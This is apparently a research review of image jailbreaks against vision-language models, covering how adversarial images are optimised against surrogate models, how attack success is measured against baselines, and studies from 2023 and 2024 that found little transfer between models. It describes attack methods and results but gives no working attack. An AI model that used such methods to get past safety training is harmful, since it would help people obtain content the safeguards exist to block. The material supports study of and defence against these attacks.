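# Transfer of image jailbreaks between vision-language models: from attacks on one model to claims of universality

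## What an image jailbreak is, and what "universal" and "transferable" mean

An image jailbreak is an image that leads a vision-language model to answer a request it should refuse. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Early commercial examples include OpenAI's GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini. LLaVA was released in 2023 with weights that anyone could download. Developers train many VLMs to refuse harmful requests. Starting in 2023, researchers found that they could overcome this training by adjusting the pixels of a single image, provided they had the model's weights. Researchers still disagree about whether such an image also works on a model whose weights the attacker has never seen.

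The dispute over transfer matters because many of the most capable models are closed. An attacker can develop an image on open models and then try it on a closed one. Images that fool one image classifier often fool others, so the same seemed likely for VLMs. How far the reported numbers support that expectation depends on what each author meant by "universal", "transferable" and "success".

### How a VLM takes in an image

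Most VLMs in the early literature are adapter-based, meaning that a smaller component, the projector, joins an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes the design step by step.

The vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each one into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of the rest of the picture. For LLaVA 1.5, a widely copied open model, the picture measures 336 pixels on each side and a patch measures 14, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The projector then converts each feature vector into the format in which the language model represents words. In the original LLaVA, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes it, the projector is a single matrix. Finally the language model receives the converted patches and the user's words as one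 sequence, and generates its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In symbols:

answer = LM([F(V(image)); embed(text)])

Here V is the encoder, F is the projector, and "embed" turns words into vectors. The language model receives a picture as a few hundred extra tokens, which need not correspond to any word. Other designs link the parts differently, for instance by giving several of the language model's layers access to the image vectors, but in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) finds the same division into encoder, language model and linking mechanism across the field.

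When developers train such a model, they often leave the encoder frozen and adjust the projector and the language model. Many do this in two stages, training the projector alone first and then both together. Karamcheti and colleagues found that a single joint stage did slightly better and used 20 to 25 per cent less training compute. The choice matters for transfer because two VLMs with the same encoder and the same original language model can still end up with different projectors, which turn the same picture into different vectors for their language models.

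Assembly affects safety too. A developer may have trained the language model to refuse harmful requests before the encoder was attached. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), a study of more than 40 open VLMs, notes that later fine-tuning can accidentally undo this training. None of the open VLMs in its overview had safety training after assembly, so some of them answer a fair share of harmful requests without any attack.

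An early-fusion VLM is trained on image and text tokens in one sequence from the start. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest version in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. It has no vision encoder; a single linear layer turns raw image patches into vectors, and one network processes them together with the text from its first layer. Across 457 trained models, they found no inherent advantage in a separate encoder.

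Researchers define early fusion differently. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for models without independent encoders. They class Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as "mid-fusion" because it has one. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists the same model as early-fusion, along with Llama 4 and Gemini, because they were trained on visual data from the start. From here on, this report uses the second definition, so an early-fusion model may still contain an encoder.

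*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that many multimodal models are still adapter-based, meaning that they add vision to a language model that learned from text alone. Early jailbreak studies relied heavily on such models. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that published work overwhelmingly used a few models such as MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, all three adapter-based. A transfer rate measured among adapter-based models is weak evidence of how well an attack transfers to models built differently.

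### Jailbreak, surrogate, target and access

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards and draw out prohibited content, from attacks on correctness, which make a model misdescribe what it sees, such as by calling a dog a cat. Schaeffer and colleagues add two conditions for a jailbreak. The answer must be of real use to someone with harmful aims, so gibberish in place of a refusal does not count, and the model must not have given that answer without the attack.

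The surrogate model is the open model the attacker uses to develop the image. The attacker then tests the finished image on the target model, which some papers call the "victim". White-box access gives the attacker a model's weights and gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would shift the probability of a given answer. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Partial knowledge, sometimes called grey-box access, is realistic for adapter-based models because a company may build a private system around a public encoder.

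A transfer attack combines white-box access to the surrogate with black-box access to the target. Other black-box attacks need no surrogate. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access. The black-box group includes attacks such as FigStep, which writes the harmful request into the picture as text and uses no gradients, so a count of black-box successes does not measure how well optimised images transfer.

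### Optimised images and readable images

Suppose a cinema runs a chatbot whose model has been trained never to reveal how a film ends. One customer uploads a beach photograph whose pixels a program has adjusted by gradient descent to make the model more likely to reveal endings. This is an optimised image jailbreak, though a person would see only a beach with some odd grain and nothing about films. Another customer uploads a photograph of a handwritten card asking how a certain film ends, and types only a request to answer the card. If the model refuses typed questions about endings but answers this one, the card is a readable-content jailbreak, which conveys the request through text, objects or symbols that the model can interpret.

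The two are likely to behave differently because the card relies on reading, which any good VLM can do, whereas the beach photograph relies on one model's particular weights. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier literature similarly: hand-designed images work on many models, but each harmful request needs its own image, while gradient-based images cover many requests but tend to overfit to the surrogate.

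The border between the two is not sharp, and *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) warns that these attacks can be sorted in more than one way. For example, Cui and colleagues' method uses gradients but pushes the optimisation towards robust structures such as letters and shapes. If such an image transfers, it takes further work to establish whether the target model responded to a pixel pattern or to something it could read.

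### Universality and transferability on a grid

Suppose three companies run film chatbots on three different models, all with the same rule about endings. Image X is a beach photograph optimised against model A. Image Y is a photograph of a card about film 1. Each cell in this invented grid lists the images that got the request answered.

| Request | Model A (surrogate for X) | Model B | Model C |
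|---|---|---|---|
| Ending of film 1 | X, Y | Y | Y |
| Ending of film 2 | X | none | none |
| Ending of film 3 | X | none | none |
| Ending of film 4 | X | none | none |

Image X works on model A for every film in the grid, so it is universal on that model. It fails on every other model, so it does not transfer. Image Y works on every model for film 1 but not for any other film, which makes it transferable but not universal. An image that worked for every film on every model would be both.

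Cui and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a sum over such a grid. They write J(q, y) = 1 if output y satisfies request q and 0 if it does not, and the ideal image maximises the total of J over all requests and all target models. The attacker, however, optimises the image on only a few sample requests and a surrogate model. Universality and transferability are claims about the rest of the grid, so success on the sample requests is poor evidence of universality, and success on the surrogate is no evidence of transferability.

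Both properties also come in degrees. In wider research on adversarial attacks, a universal attack strictly means one that succeeds for all possible inputs. Schaeffer and colleagues use the word more loosely, for images that draw a diverse range of harmful answers from the attacked model. By that standard, the images they optimised against single VLMs behaved like image X. FigStep is a real attack that works like image Y, since it needs a new picture for every request.

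The same team's overview of 18 earlier papers on attacking VLMs has one column for universality and another for transferability. Only one paper, by Niu and colleagues in 2024, has an unqualified yes in both, and Schaeffer and colleagues dispute its transfer result. Nine of the 18 have no entry for universality because the team found no result either way. The overview shows that researchers had rarely tested a jailbreak image for both properties, but it isn't a count of failed jailbreaks, because some of the attacks aimed to produce wrong captions or toxic language instead of answers to harmful requests.

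"Universal" also has other meanings. Jain and colleagues use it for triggers that work across prompts, and elsewhere for visual patterns that work across models, which is transferability in the sense of the grid. Developers of frontier models call a jailbreak universal when one method defeats a single system's safeguards across a whole domain of requests, even if the method supplies a new prompt or picture each time. By that standard the card trick could count as universal, because anyone can write another card, although each card serves only one request. In Cui and colleagues' term "cross-target", a "target" is a harmful request, not a model.

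From here on, universality means that one fixed attack succeeds on many different harmful requests, and transferability means that it succeeds on models it was not made against. Where an author uses the words differently, this report follows the grid.

### Attack success rate and gain over baseline

The usual summary of a column is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. An ASR taken alone leaves open how many of the same requests the model would have answered anyway. Gain over baseline supplies the missing comparison: it is the ASR with the attack minus the ASR without it, on the same model and the same requests. Two invented results show the difference:

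- Model B answers 62 of 100 requests with the image and 58 without it: ASR 62%, gain 4 points.
- Model C answers 31 of 100 requests with the image and 2 without it: ASR 31%, gain 29 points.

The image raised the attack success rate (ASR) far more on model C than on model B, although the ASR was twice as high on model B, which already answered most of the requests without the image. The gain in ASR can also mislead, since a model that already answers 95 of 100 requests can gain at most 5 points, so the ASR and the gain are best reported together.

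This problem also occurs in published work. Niu and colleagues reported an ASR of about 25 per cent for transfer to LLaVA but gave no baseline refusal rates. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their own VLMs, including LLaVA 1.5, had roughly the same ASR with no attack. The ASR that Niu and colleagues reported therefore cannot establish a gain, although the match does not prove that the gain was zero, because the two teams judged answers by different rules.

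It is harder to tell how much an image contributes when the attack also changes the wording of the request. HADES, a 2024 attack that places harmful content in an image, raised harmful responses by 20 to 40 percentage points across models. But it also altered the text, and *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) objects that such a design cannot separate the image's contribution from that of the wording. A text-only baseline, the ASR of the attack's wording without its image, makes it possible to separate them. Suppose the attack on model C also rephrased the request, and the rephrasing alone drew 27 answers. The gain over baseline would still be 29 points, but the image would have added only 4 of them.

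## 2023: images optimised against one model

Two papers from June 2023 and one from September described the first optimised image jailbreaks. Each team had white-box access to the open VLMs it attacked and succeeded against them. Transfer to other models was a secondary question in all three papers, but research on image classifiers, and soon afterwards on text-only language models, gave good reason to expect it.

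### Why transfer seemed likely

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that tiny changes to the pixels could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and that other classifiers often mislabelled the altered picture too. Papernot and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, reported further transfer between classifiers in 2016. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presented a single faint pattern that made a classifier mislabel most natural pictures, and found that it generalised very well to other networks. "Universal" here meant that one pattern worked on many pictures, not on many requests.

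Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They considered universal attacks especially dangerous because anyone can reuse them without access to the target model, and because they often transfer to other models.

The closest precedent came a month after the first image papers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a short string of text, called a suffix, that made small open models likely to agree to 25 harmful requests. They then added the suffix to 388 other requests and sent them to closed chatbots. These are their attack success rates, in per cent:

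| Target model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column counts a request as answered if at least one of four suffixes worked, so it measures the success of an attacker who keeps trying rather than that of one universal suffix. For PaLM-2, the team also drew eight answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any of them complied. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the GPT models than its table does. Still, a single suffix raised the success rate 45.6 points above baseline on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 points on GPT-4, which is substantial transfer to models whose weights the team had never seen.

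Two details in the paper suggested limits to transfer. The GPT models were easier targets than Claude, and Zou and colleagues thought this might be because Vicuna, one of the surrogate models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, although the suffix kept fitting the surrogates slightly better.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) later tested how far this transfer extended. They remade suffixes with the same method and sets of surrogates, tried them on 13 open models and reported the gain over baseline. Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B Chat, the larger of two Gemma models and one of two Starling models, even for the requests used in the optimisation. All three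 had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes made on either the 7-billion or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat did not work on the other.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put limited weight on the results for closed models, because the developers might since have patched the models or placed filters around them. They claimed only that this method does not reliably find widely transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes cannot exist. The 2023 result is therefore still evidence that some suffixes transfer to some models. Nobody had yet published this check in 2023, when the third image team set out to follow Zou's paper.

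### Success with white-box access

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model trained to be harmless stays harmless when someone constructs the worst possible input. They first tested text attacks. The stronger of two existing search methods made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8 per cent of cases, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the search was poor. To check the search, they used an older model, GPT-2, to build puzzles that they already knew from brute force had solutions. The stronger method solved only 11 per cent. Its low success rate on Vicuna was therefore weak evidence of safety, and the same caution applies to a failed attempt at transfer.

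Images proved far easier to optimise than text, because a program can adjust pixels in very small steps but has to replace whole words. Carlini and colleagues optimised images so that the model's reply would begin with a chosen toxic phrase. They attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, and succeeded every time. LLaVA needed the smallest changes to the starting image. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, although the average distortions they report differ by a factor of only three to five.

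That 100 per cent is the share of harmless conversations in which the reply contained the toxic phrase, which the team checked by searching for the word, so it is not an attack success rate in the sense used so far. The team also showed a few cases in which a model refused a harmful request and then complied once it received an image, though they described one of the resulting answers as rather poor advice. The experiment established that an image can control what these models write, but it provided only these few examples of an image jailbreaking them.

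Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, measured jailbreaks more directly. They optimised an image to make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. No harmful request played any part in the optimisation. They then paired the finished image with 40 harmful requests, drew ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4, and judged the answers by hand. With an image whose pixels they had changed without limit, the results in per cent were:

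| Type of request | Ordinary image | Optimised image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on an identity group | 26.2 | 78.5 | 52.3 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 91.1 | 42.2 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 84.0 | 33.9 |
| Hostility to the human race | 20.0 | 63.3 | 43.3 |

The middle two rows are the best evidence of universality, because the 66 sentences contained neither disinformation nor instructions for crime. They also show that MiniGPT-4's safeguards were already weak, since it complied about half the time with an ordinary picture. Forty requests make a small test, so the team added 1,000 prompts from an existing collection and used automatic tools to judge the answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4 per cent of answers with an ordinary picture and 23.2 per cent with the same optimised image. The gain was much smaller than in the forty-request test, but the two are hard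 to compare because the requests and the judge were different.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues obtained the clearest white-box result of the three in *Image Hijacks* (2023). They attacked a version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, a language model with comparatively thorough safety training. They optimised images on one set of harmful requests, tested them on 100 others, and judged the answers by hand. The ASR was 4 per cent with an unaltered photograph and 92 per cent with the best optimised images.

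In the same experiment, a text suffix made with the method of Zou and colleagues reached 82 per cent on the same model, so the image was only somewhat better than text for jailbreaking. An image with no limit on its pixel changes reached only 64 per cent. Bailey and colleagues suspected that this image had overfitted to the opening words they were training it to elicit, so that the model began to agree but then failed to answer the request.

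### What happened on other models

In their main experiments, Carlini and colleagues ran each image only on the model it was made for. Qi and colleagues tested transfer among three models: MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and a LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat. They optimised four images against each model, which differed in how far the pixels could depart from the original picture, and tried each image on the other two models.

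For this they gave the target model 1,225 text openings, chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations, instead of the 40 requests. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the continuations. The figures below are the percentage of outputs with at least one of six toxic traits. The paper's main table shows only the best of the four images for each pair of models. The last two columns here are calculated from the full results in its appendix.

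| Surrogate → target | No attack | Best image | Average of four images | Images below the no-attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 57.5 | 55.0 | 0 |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 52.4 | 45.1 | 0 |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 46.5 | 37.5 | 1 |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 34.2 | 3 |
| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2 | 20.6 | 11.5 | 2 |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2 | 17.9 | 12.1 | 1 |

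Qi and colleagues concluded that toxicity rose significantly and consistently on the other models. The best images support this, with gains of 9 to 23 points, but the average gains were less consistent. Between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, the average gain was 21 points in one direction and 10 in the other. It was about 3 points or less in every pair that included LLaVA, and slightly negative from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4. Seven of the 24 transfers left the target model less toxic than it was with no attack, though a few of those differences are small enough to be noise.

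The best of the four results is a poor estimate of how any one image would perform on a new model, because the image was chosen after the test. It does fairly describe what an attacker might achieve by trying all four images and keeping whichever worked. The best image also differed from pair to pair. On LLaVA, the most tightly restricted images transferred best, and the unrestricted ones reduced toxicity.

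Transfer was strongest between two models that attached similar vision encoders to Vicuna and left the language model unchanged. The LLaVA model tested used Llama 2 Chat instead. Similarity between surrogate and target may therefore explain the result, but an experiment with only three models can't show which shared part mattered. The stronger safety training of Llama 2 Chat may also explain the low figures on LLaVA.

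The choice of measure also limits the result. A model that continues an unpleasant passage in unpleasant language might still refuse all 40 harmful requests from the main experiment, which Qi and colleagues did not run across models. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the images made other models more toxic but find no demonstration of full jailbreak transfer. They add that a separate team, Chen and colleagues, confirmed that these images transfer poorly.

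Besides jailbreaks, Bailey and colleagues made images that forced a model to reply with one exact sentence whatever the user asked, and they tested whether these images transferred. Those made on LLaVA had a 0 per cent success rate on BLIP-2, a VLM with a quite different language model, and those made on BLIP-2 had the same rate on LLaVA.

They then followed Zou and colleagues in optimising one image against two surrogates at once, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The image worked 99.8 per cent of the time on LLaVA and 80.6 per cent on InstructBLIP, but again 0 per cent on BLIP-2. The test favoured transfer, because the team ran the optimisation several times and reported the run that came closest to working on BLIP-2.

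Although the attack scored zero on BLIP-2, the team also tracked the model's loss, which falls as the wanted sentence becomes more probable, and saw it drop from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that figure is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of each correct token rose from about 0.7 per cent (e⁻⁵) to between 2 and 5 per cent (e⁻⁴ to e⁻³). That increase is far too small to produce a whole sentence word for word, but the team took it as a sign that a larger group of surrogates might succeed.

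The test required an exact sentence, so it is weak evidence for or against the transfer of jailbreaks. A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives any one of many harmful answers, so an image that shifts probabilities only slightly might still make a weakly guarded model answer. Bailey and colleagues reported no transfer test for their jailbreak images. In informal trials, they found that images meant to make a model treat a false fact as true also failed on other models. They knew of images by other researchers that transferred between VLMs, but those images changed what a model took the picture to show and carried no hidden instruction.

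By the end of 2023, none of these papers had reported a measured case of an optimised image making a second model answer harmful requests, and none had tested thoroughly for one.

### Universal across requests, specific to a model

It may seem odd that an image could work on a hundred unfamiliar requests and on no unfamiliar model. The way the teams made the images goes some way towards explaining it. In simplified form, the optimisation looks for the image x that minimises

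L(x) = − Σᵢ log p_M(yᵢ | x, qᵢ)

where M is the surrogate model, qᵢ is a sample request and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. (Qi and colleagues left out the requests and used only their 66 sentences as the yᵢ.) The sum runs over many texts, so a pixel pattern that helps with only one of them earns little, and the process favours patterns that help with most. That is why the image tends to work on new requests as well. But M stays the same throughout. A pattern that exploits some peculiarity of M's weights lowers L(x) just as much as one that would work on any model, and nothing in the formula prefers the second.

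Developers can adapt a language model to a task without changing its weights, by tuning a set of input vectors that precede the user's words. Qi and colleagues observed that optimising an image is technically the same procedure with a malicious purpose. In MiniGPT-4, an image supplies 32 such vectors. The attack tunes them to one language model. Another VLM makes different vectors from the same pixels, and its language model may process them as an ordinary, if noisy, picture.

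This explains why an optimised image might not transfer, but not why transfer was so rare. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also designed their pattern to work across pictures, not across networks, yet it transferred to other classifiers. And when Bailey and colleagues optimised an image against two models together, it worked on both but still failed on a third. Something about VLMs, or about eliciting a long answer rather than a wrong label, seemed to make transfer harder than earlier attacks on classifiers had suggested.

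The main question in these papers was whether safety training holds up against an attacker who has the model's weights. One working image is enough to answer that, so none of this was a defect by the papers' own standards. Carlini and colleagues stated that they were mostly not concerned with any particular practical attacker and wanted to measure a model's worst-case behaviour. They could hardly have tested the leading closed models anyway, because GPT-4's image input was not yet publicly available when they ran their experiments.

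Qi and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues also had practical attackers in mind. The white-box results covered many of these attackers, because anyone who downloads an open model has its weights, and so does anyone who attacks a product built on an unmodified open model. Qi and colleagues wrote that attacks on proprietary models through open surrogates "could be a practical risk", and supported this with a preliminary transfer test among three open models.

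Bailey and colleagues ended their discussion of transfer by asking others to try larger groups of surrogates. Bailey and a co-author, Scott Emmons, took part in the large 2024 study that did so.

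## 2024: the tests that found almost no transfer

*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, February 2024) reported image jailbreaks that transferred to four open models. Three other teams tested transfer that year and found little or none. The largest of these tests, by Schaeffer and colleagues, also gives some idea of how similar two models must be for a jailbreak to transfer between them.

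### The claim under test

Niu and colleagues optimised images to make a model open its reply with agreement. They used 25 harmful requests for the optimisation and 100 others for the test. All their surrogates were versions of MiniGPT-4: two used Vicuna language models of different sizes and the third used Llama 2. An image made against the Llama 2 version alone drew answers to 92 per cent of the new requests from that same model. The team then optimised images against two or three of the surrogates together and tried them on four models that had played no part in the optimisation. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

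| Images and surrogates | mPLUG-Owl2 | LLaVA | MiniGPT-v2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, two surrogates | 49 | 24 | 34 | 23 |
| One image, three surrogates | 55 | 25 | 41 | 24 |
| Two images, three surrogates, average | 42 | 21 | 30 | 19 |
| Two images, three surrogates, pooled | 59 | 28 | 59 | 33 |

The paper's headline figures come from the last row, for which the team ran the optimisation twice from different random seeds and, following Zou and colleagues, apparently counted a request as answered if either image worked. Like the best-of-four figures in the earlier test by Qi and colleagues, these figures apply to an attacker who gets more than one try. A single image did worse, and how much worse seems to have depended on the random seed. If the image in the second row is one of the two behind the average, the other must have scored only 29, 17, 19 and 14 per cent.

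Niu and colleagues also concluded that more surrogates give better transfer, because the rates in the second row are higher than those in the first. But the average of the two three-surrogate images is lower than the two-surrogate result on each of the four targets. With 100 requests, the standard error of a rate near 50 per cent is about 5 percentage points, so most of the differences between the first two rows could be chance.

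The kind of reply counted as a success matters even more. The team sorted successes into harmful content that directly answers the request, replies partly about the request and partly about the picture, and replies that only repeat or rephrase the request. Every success on mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA was a direct answer, but direct answers made up only 25 of the 59 points on MiniGPT-v2 and 6 of the 33 on InstructBLIP. Since a jailbreak has to produce a useful answer, transfer to InstructBLIP was close to nothing.

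Schaeffer and colleagues used requests from the same collection, AdvBench, and found no such transfer. In an appendix, they say they are not sure why the results differ and offer five conjectures. The most serious is the lack of a baseline without an image. They took the request from an example that Niu and colleagues had printed as a successful transfer to LLaVA, gave it to LLaVA without an image, and got almost the same answer. They also point out that many of the reported rates differ by about 5 points, while their own scores varied by about 10 points from sampling randomness alone. They could not work out how Niu and colleagues had assigned replies to the three categories.

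The remaining two conjectures fit the published description less well. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Niu and colleagues counted any reply that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success, so even nonsense would pass. Niu and colleagues write that they counted irrelevant replies as failures. The code may differ from the paper's description. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that some papers in this field misreport their methods, though they don't say whether they mean this one.

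They also suggest that Niu and colleagues started from pictures of harmful objects, in which case a reply about the picture could easily count as a success. Niu and colleagues' paper describes a plain grey starting image for this kind of attack, and pictures of harmful objects only for a separate experiment. Yet its second category of success includes descriptions of "harmful image content", which is hard to reconcile with a grey starting image.

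Most of these objections don't apply to the 59 per cent on mPLUG-Owl2, since it consists entirely of direct answers. But neither paper reports how often mPLUG-Owl2 answers the same requests with an ordinary picture, so the attack may have raised the rate a lot or not at all.

### Earlier attacks on GPT-4V and four open models

In April 2024 another team published the comparison with a baseline that Niu and colleagues had left out, though for other attacks. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, made images on MiniGPT-4 with the methods of Qi and colleagues and of Bailey and colleagues, and tried them on five further VLMs. They used 1,445 harmful questions. The judge was Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of replies that it classified as harmful:

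| Target model | No attack | Image by Qi's method | Image by Bailey's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (the surrogate) | 9.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Fuyu | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| CogVLM | 7.0 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4V | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The images gained 24 and 27 points on the surrogate but at most 2.7 points on the other models. On LLaVA 1.5 and Fuyu, they drew fewer harmful replies than the question alone. The appendix gives results for two more images by each method, made with tighter or looser limits on the pixel changes, and none of the thirty transfers gained more than 2.7 points. CogVLM is the only target on which all six images scored above the baseline. It uses Vicuna as its language model, as MiniGPT-4 does, but so does LLaVA 1.5, on which all six scored below the baseline.

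The same paper also tests text attacks, which helps to separate the difficulty of transferring an image from the difficulty of the test. A suffix made on the open language model Guanaco, using the method of Zou and colleagues, raised the rate on Vicuna from 11.0 to 36.4 per cent. Another, made on Guanaco and Vicuna together, raised it from 8.9 to 24.5 per cent on ChatGLM2 and from 0.7 to 2.4 per cent on GPT-4. The suffixes had almost no effect on Llama 2. Text attacks transferred unevenly, but much better than images did with the same questions and judge.

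Chen and colleagues also scored every reply by checking for stock refusal phrases, and the results differed greatly from Llama Guard's. With no attack, 99.9 per cent of Fuyu's replies contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard classified only 8.7 per cent as harmful. Counting missing refusals can therefore make an attack seem to transfer when it hardly does. On Qwen-VL-Chat, one of the images made by Qi's method raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase by 19 points, from 23.5 to 42.6 per cent, but raised the share that Llama Guard classified as harmful by only half a point. The image changed how Qwen-VL-Chat worded its replies but hardly made them more harmful.

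These figures are also relevant to the dispute over how the previous test was scored. LLaVA 1.5 avoided refusal phrases 74 per cent of the time without any attack. If Niu and colleagues had simply counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, they would probably have reported a rate for LLaVA well above 24 to 28 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the requests and the version of LLaVA differ, but it gives some support to their account of how they scored.

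GPT-4V gave no harmful reply in any of the comparisons in the table. Chen and colleagues attribute this to both attacks leaving the question unchanged, which lets GPT-4V recognise the harm in the text and refuse. They may well be right, but the baseline was also zero, and an outsider cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter around it did. The images were also never meant to transfer, and each came from a single surrogate with weak safeguards.

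### More than forty models

Schaeffer and colleagues tried the larger groups of surrogates that Bailey and colleagues had asked for. They released their study in July 2024 as *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* and published it at the ICLR conference in 2025 as *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*.

Their main advantage over earlier teams was their choice of models. Earlier experiments had compared a few ready-made models that differed in many ways at once. Most of the models in this study came from Prismatic, the collection that Karamcheti and colleagues had built to compare VLM designs, in which two models may differ in a single respect. The team added 18 new VLMs by joining each of six recent language models to each of three vision encoders, one of which combines two encoders. Each of these 18 models shares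 its encoder with five others, its language model with two, and neither part with the remaining ten. If a shared part were enough for transfer, tests on these models should show it.

The optimisation extends the formula given for the 2023 attacks. Instead of one surrogate M there is now a set of them, and the program looks for the image x that minimises

L(x) = − Σₖ Σₙ log pₖ(yₙ | x, qₙ)

where k runs over the surrogate models and n over pairs of a harmful request qₙ and a harmful answer yₙ. The team used three collections of such pairs. One was AdvBench, whose answers all begin in the same formulaic way. Another was a hand-edited selection from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke its models. The last and largest held 60,000 machine-written pairs on 51 topics. In each case the team kept some of the pairs aside for testing, so that success on the attacked model would also be evidence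 of universality.

They measured success in two ways. The first was cross-entropy, the quantity L(x) itself, computed on pairs that the optimisation had not used. This takes little compute and needs no judge, but it does not account for equally harmful answers in other words. For the second measure, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rated each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking). The team had also tried two purpose-built judges but dropped them because their verdicts often disagreed with the researchers' own. One was a later version of the Llama Guard that Chen and colleagues had relied on, which is a reason to be cautious about any single percentage in their table.

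The Opus scores are easy to mistake for attack success rates. The team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, which for an average rating r gives

score = (r − 1) / 4

A score of 87.5 per cent therefore means an average rating of 4.5. A score of 50 per cent could mean that half the replies were fully harmful and half were safe, or that all of them were partly harmful. The percentages below cannot be compared directly with those of Niu or Chen.

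In the first experiment, the team optimised images against 30 VLMs one at a time. The published version by Schaeffer and colleagues lists two models from outside Prismatic among them, DeepSeek-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised against, and safety training in the language model made no visible difference even to how long this took. To test transfer, the team compared other models' scores with the finished image to their scores with the starting image. They found no transfer to any of these models, even when the models shared an encoder or a language model. The collection of requests used made no difference, nor did starting from random noise or a photograph.

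Thirty models allow up to 870 ordered pairs of surrogate and target, compared with six in the test by Qi and colleagues. But the thirty-model test had a reported 10-point fluctuation in its scores, so an image that reliably added 3 or 4 points on a new model could have been counted as "no transfer".

The team next assembled three sets of eight VLMs and optimised one image against each set. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set, even on requests not used in the optimisation, but no model outside it. Surprisingly, jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one and ended at the same loss. If there were only a few ways to jailbreak a VLM with an image, each added model should have narrowed the search and made it harder. Apparently an image can hold enough to jailbreak eight models without containing anything that works on a ninth. By contrast, Zou and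 colleagues had used a handful of small surrogate models to obtain text suffixes that worked on GPT-3.5.

### Transfer between near-identical models

After finding no transfer between different models, the team investigated how similar models had to be for transfer to appear. They attacked one Prismatic model, which combines a CLIP vision encoder with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model and was trained for one epoch on the LLaVA 1.5 training data. The target models had the same encoder, the same original language model and a projector initialized with the same random values. They differed from the attacked model only in how they were trained.

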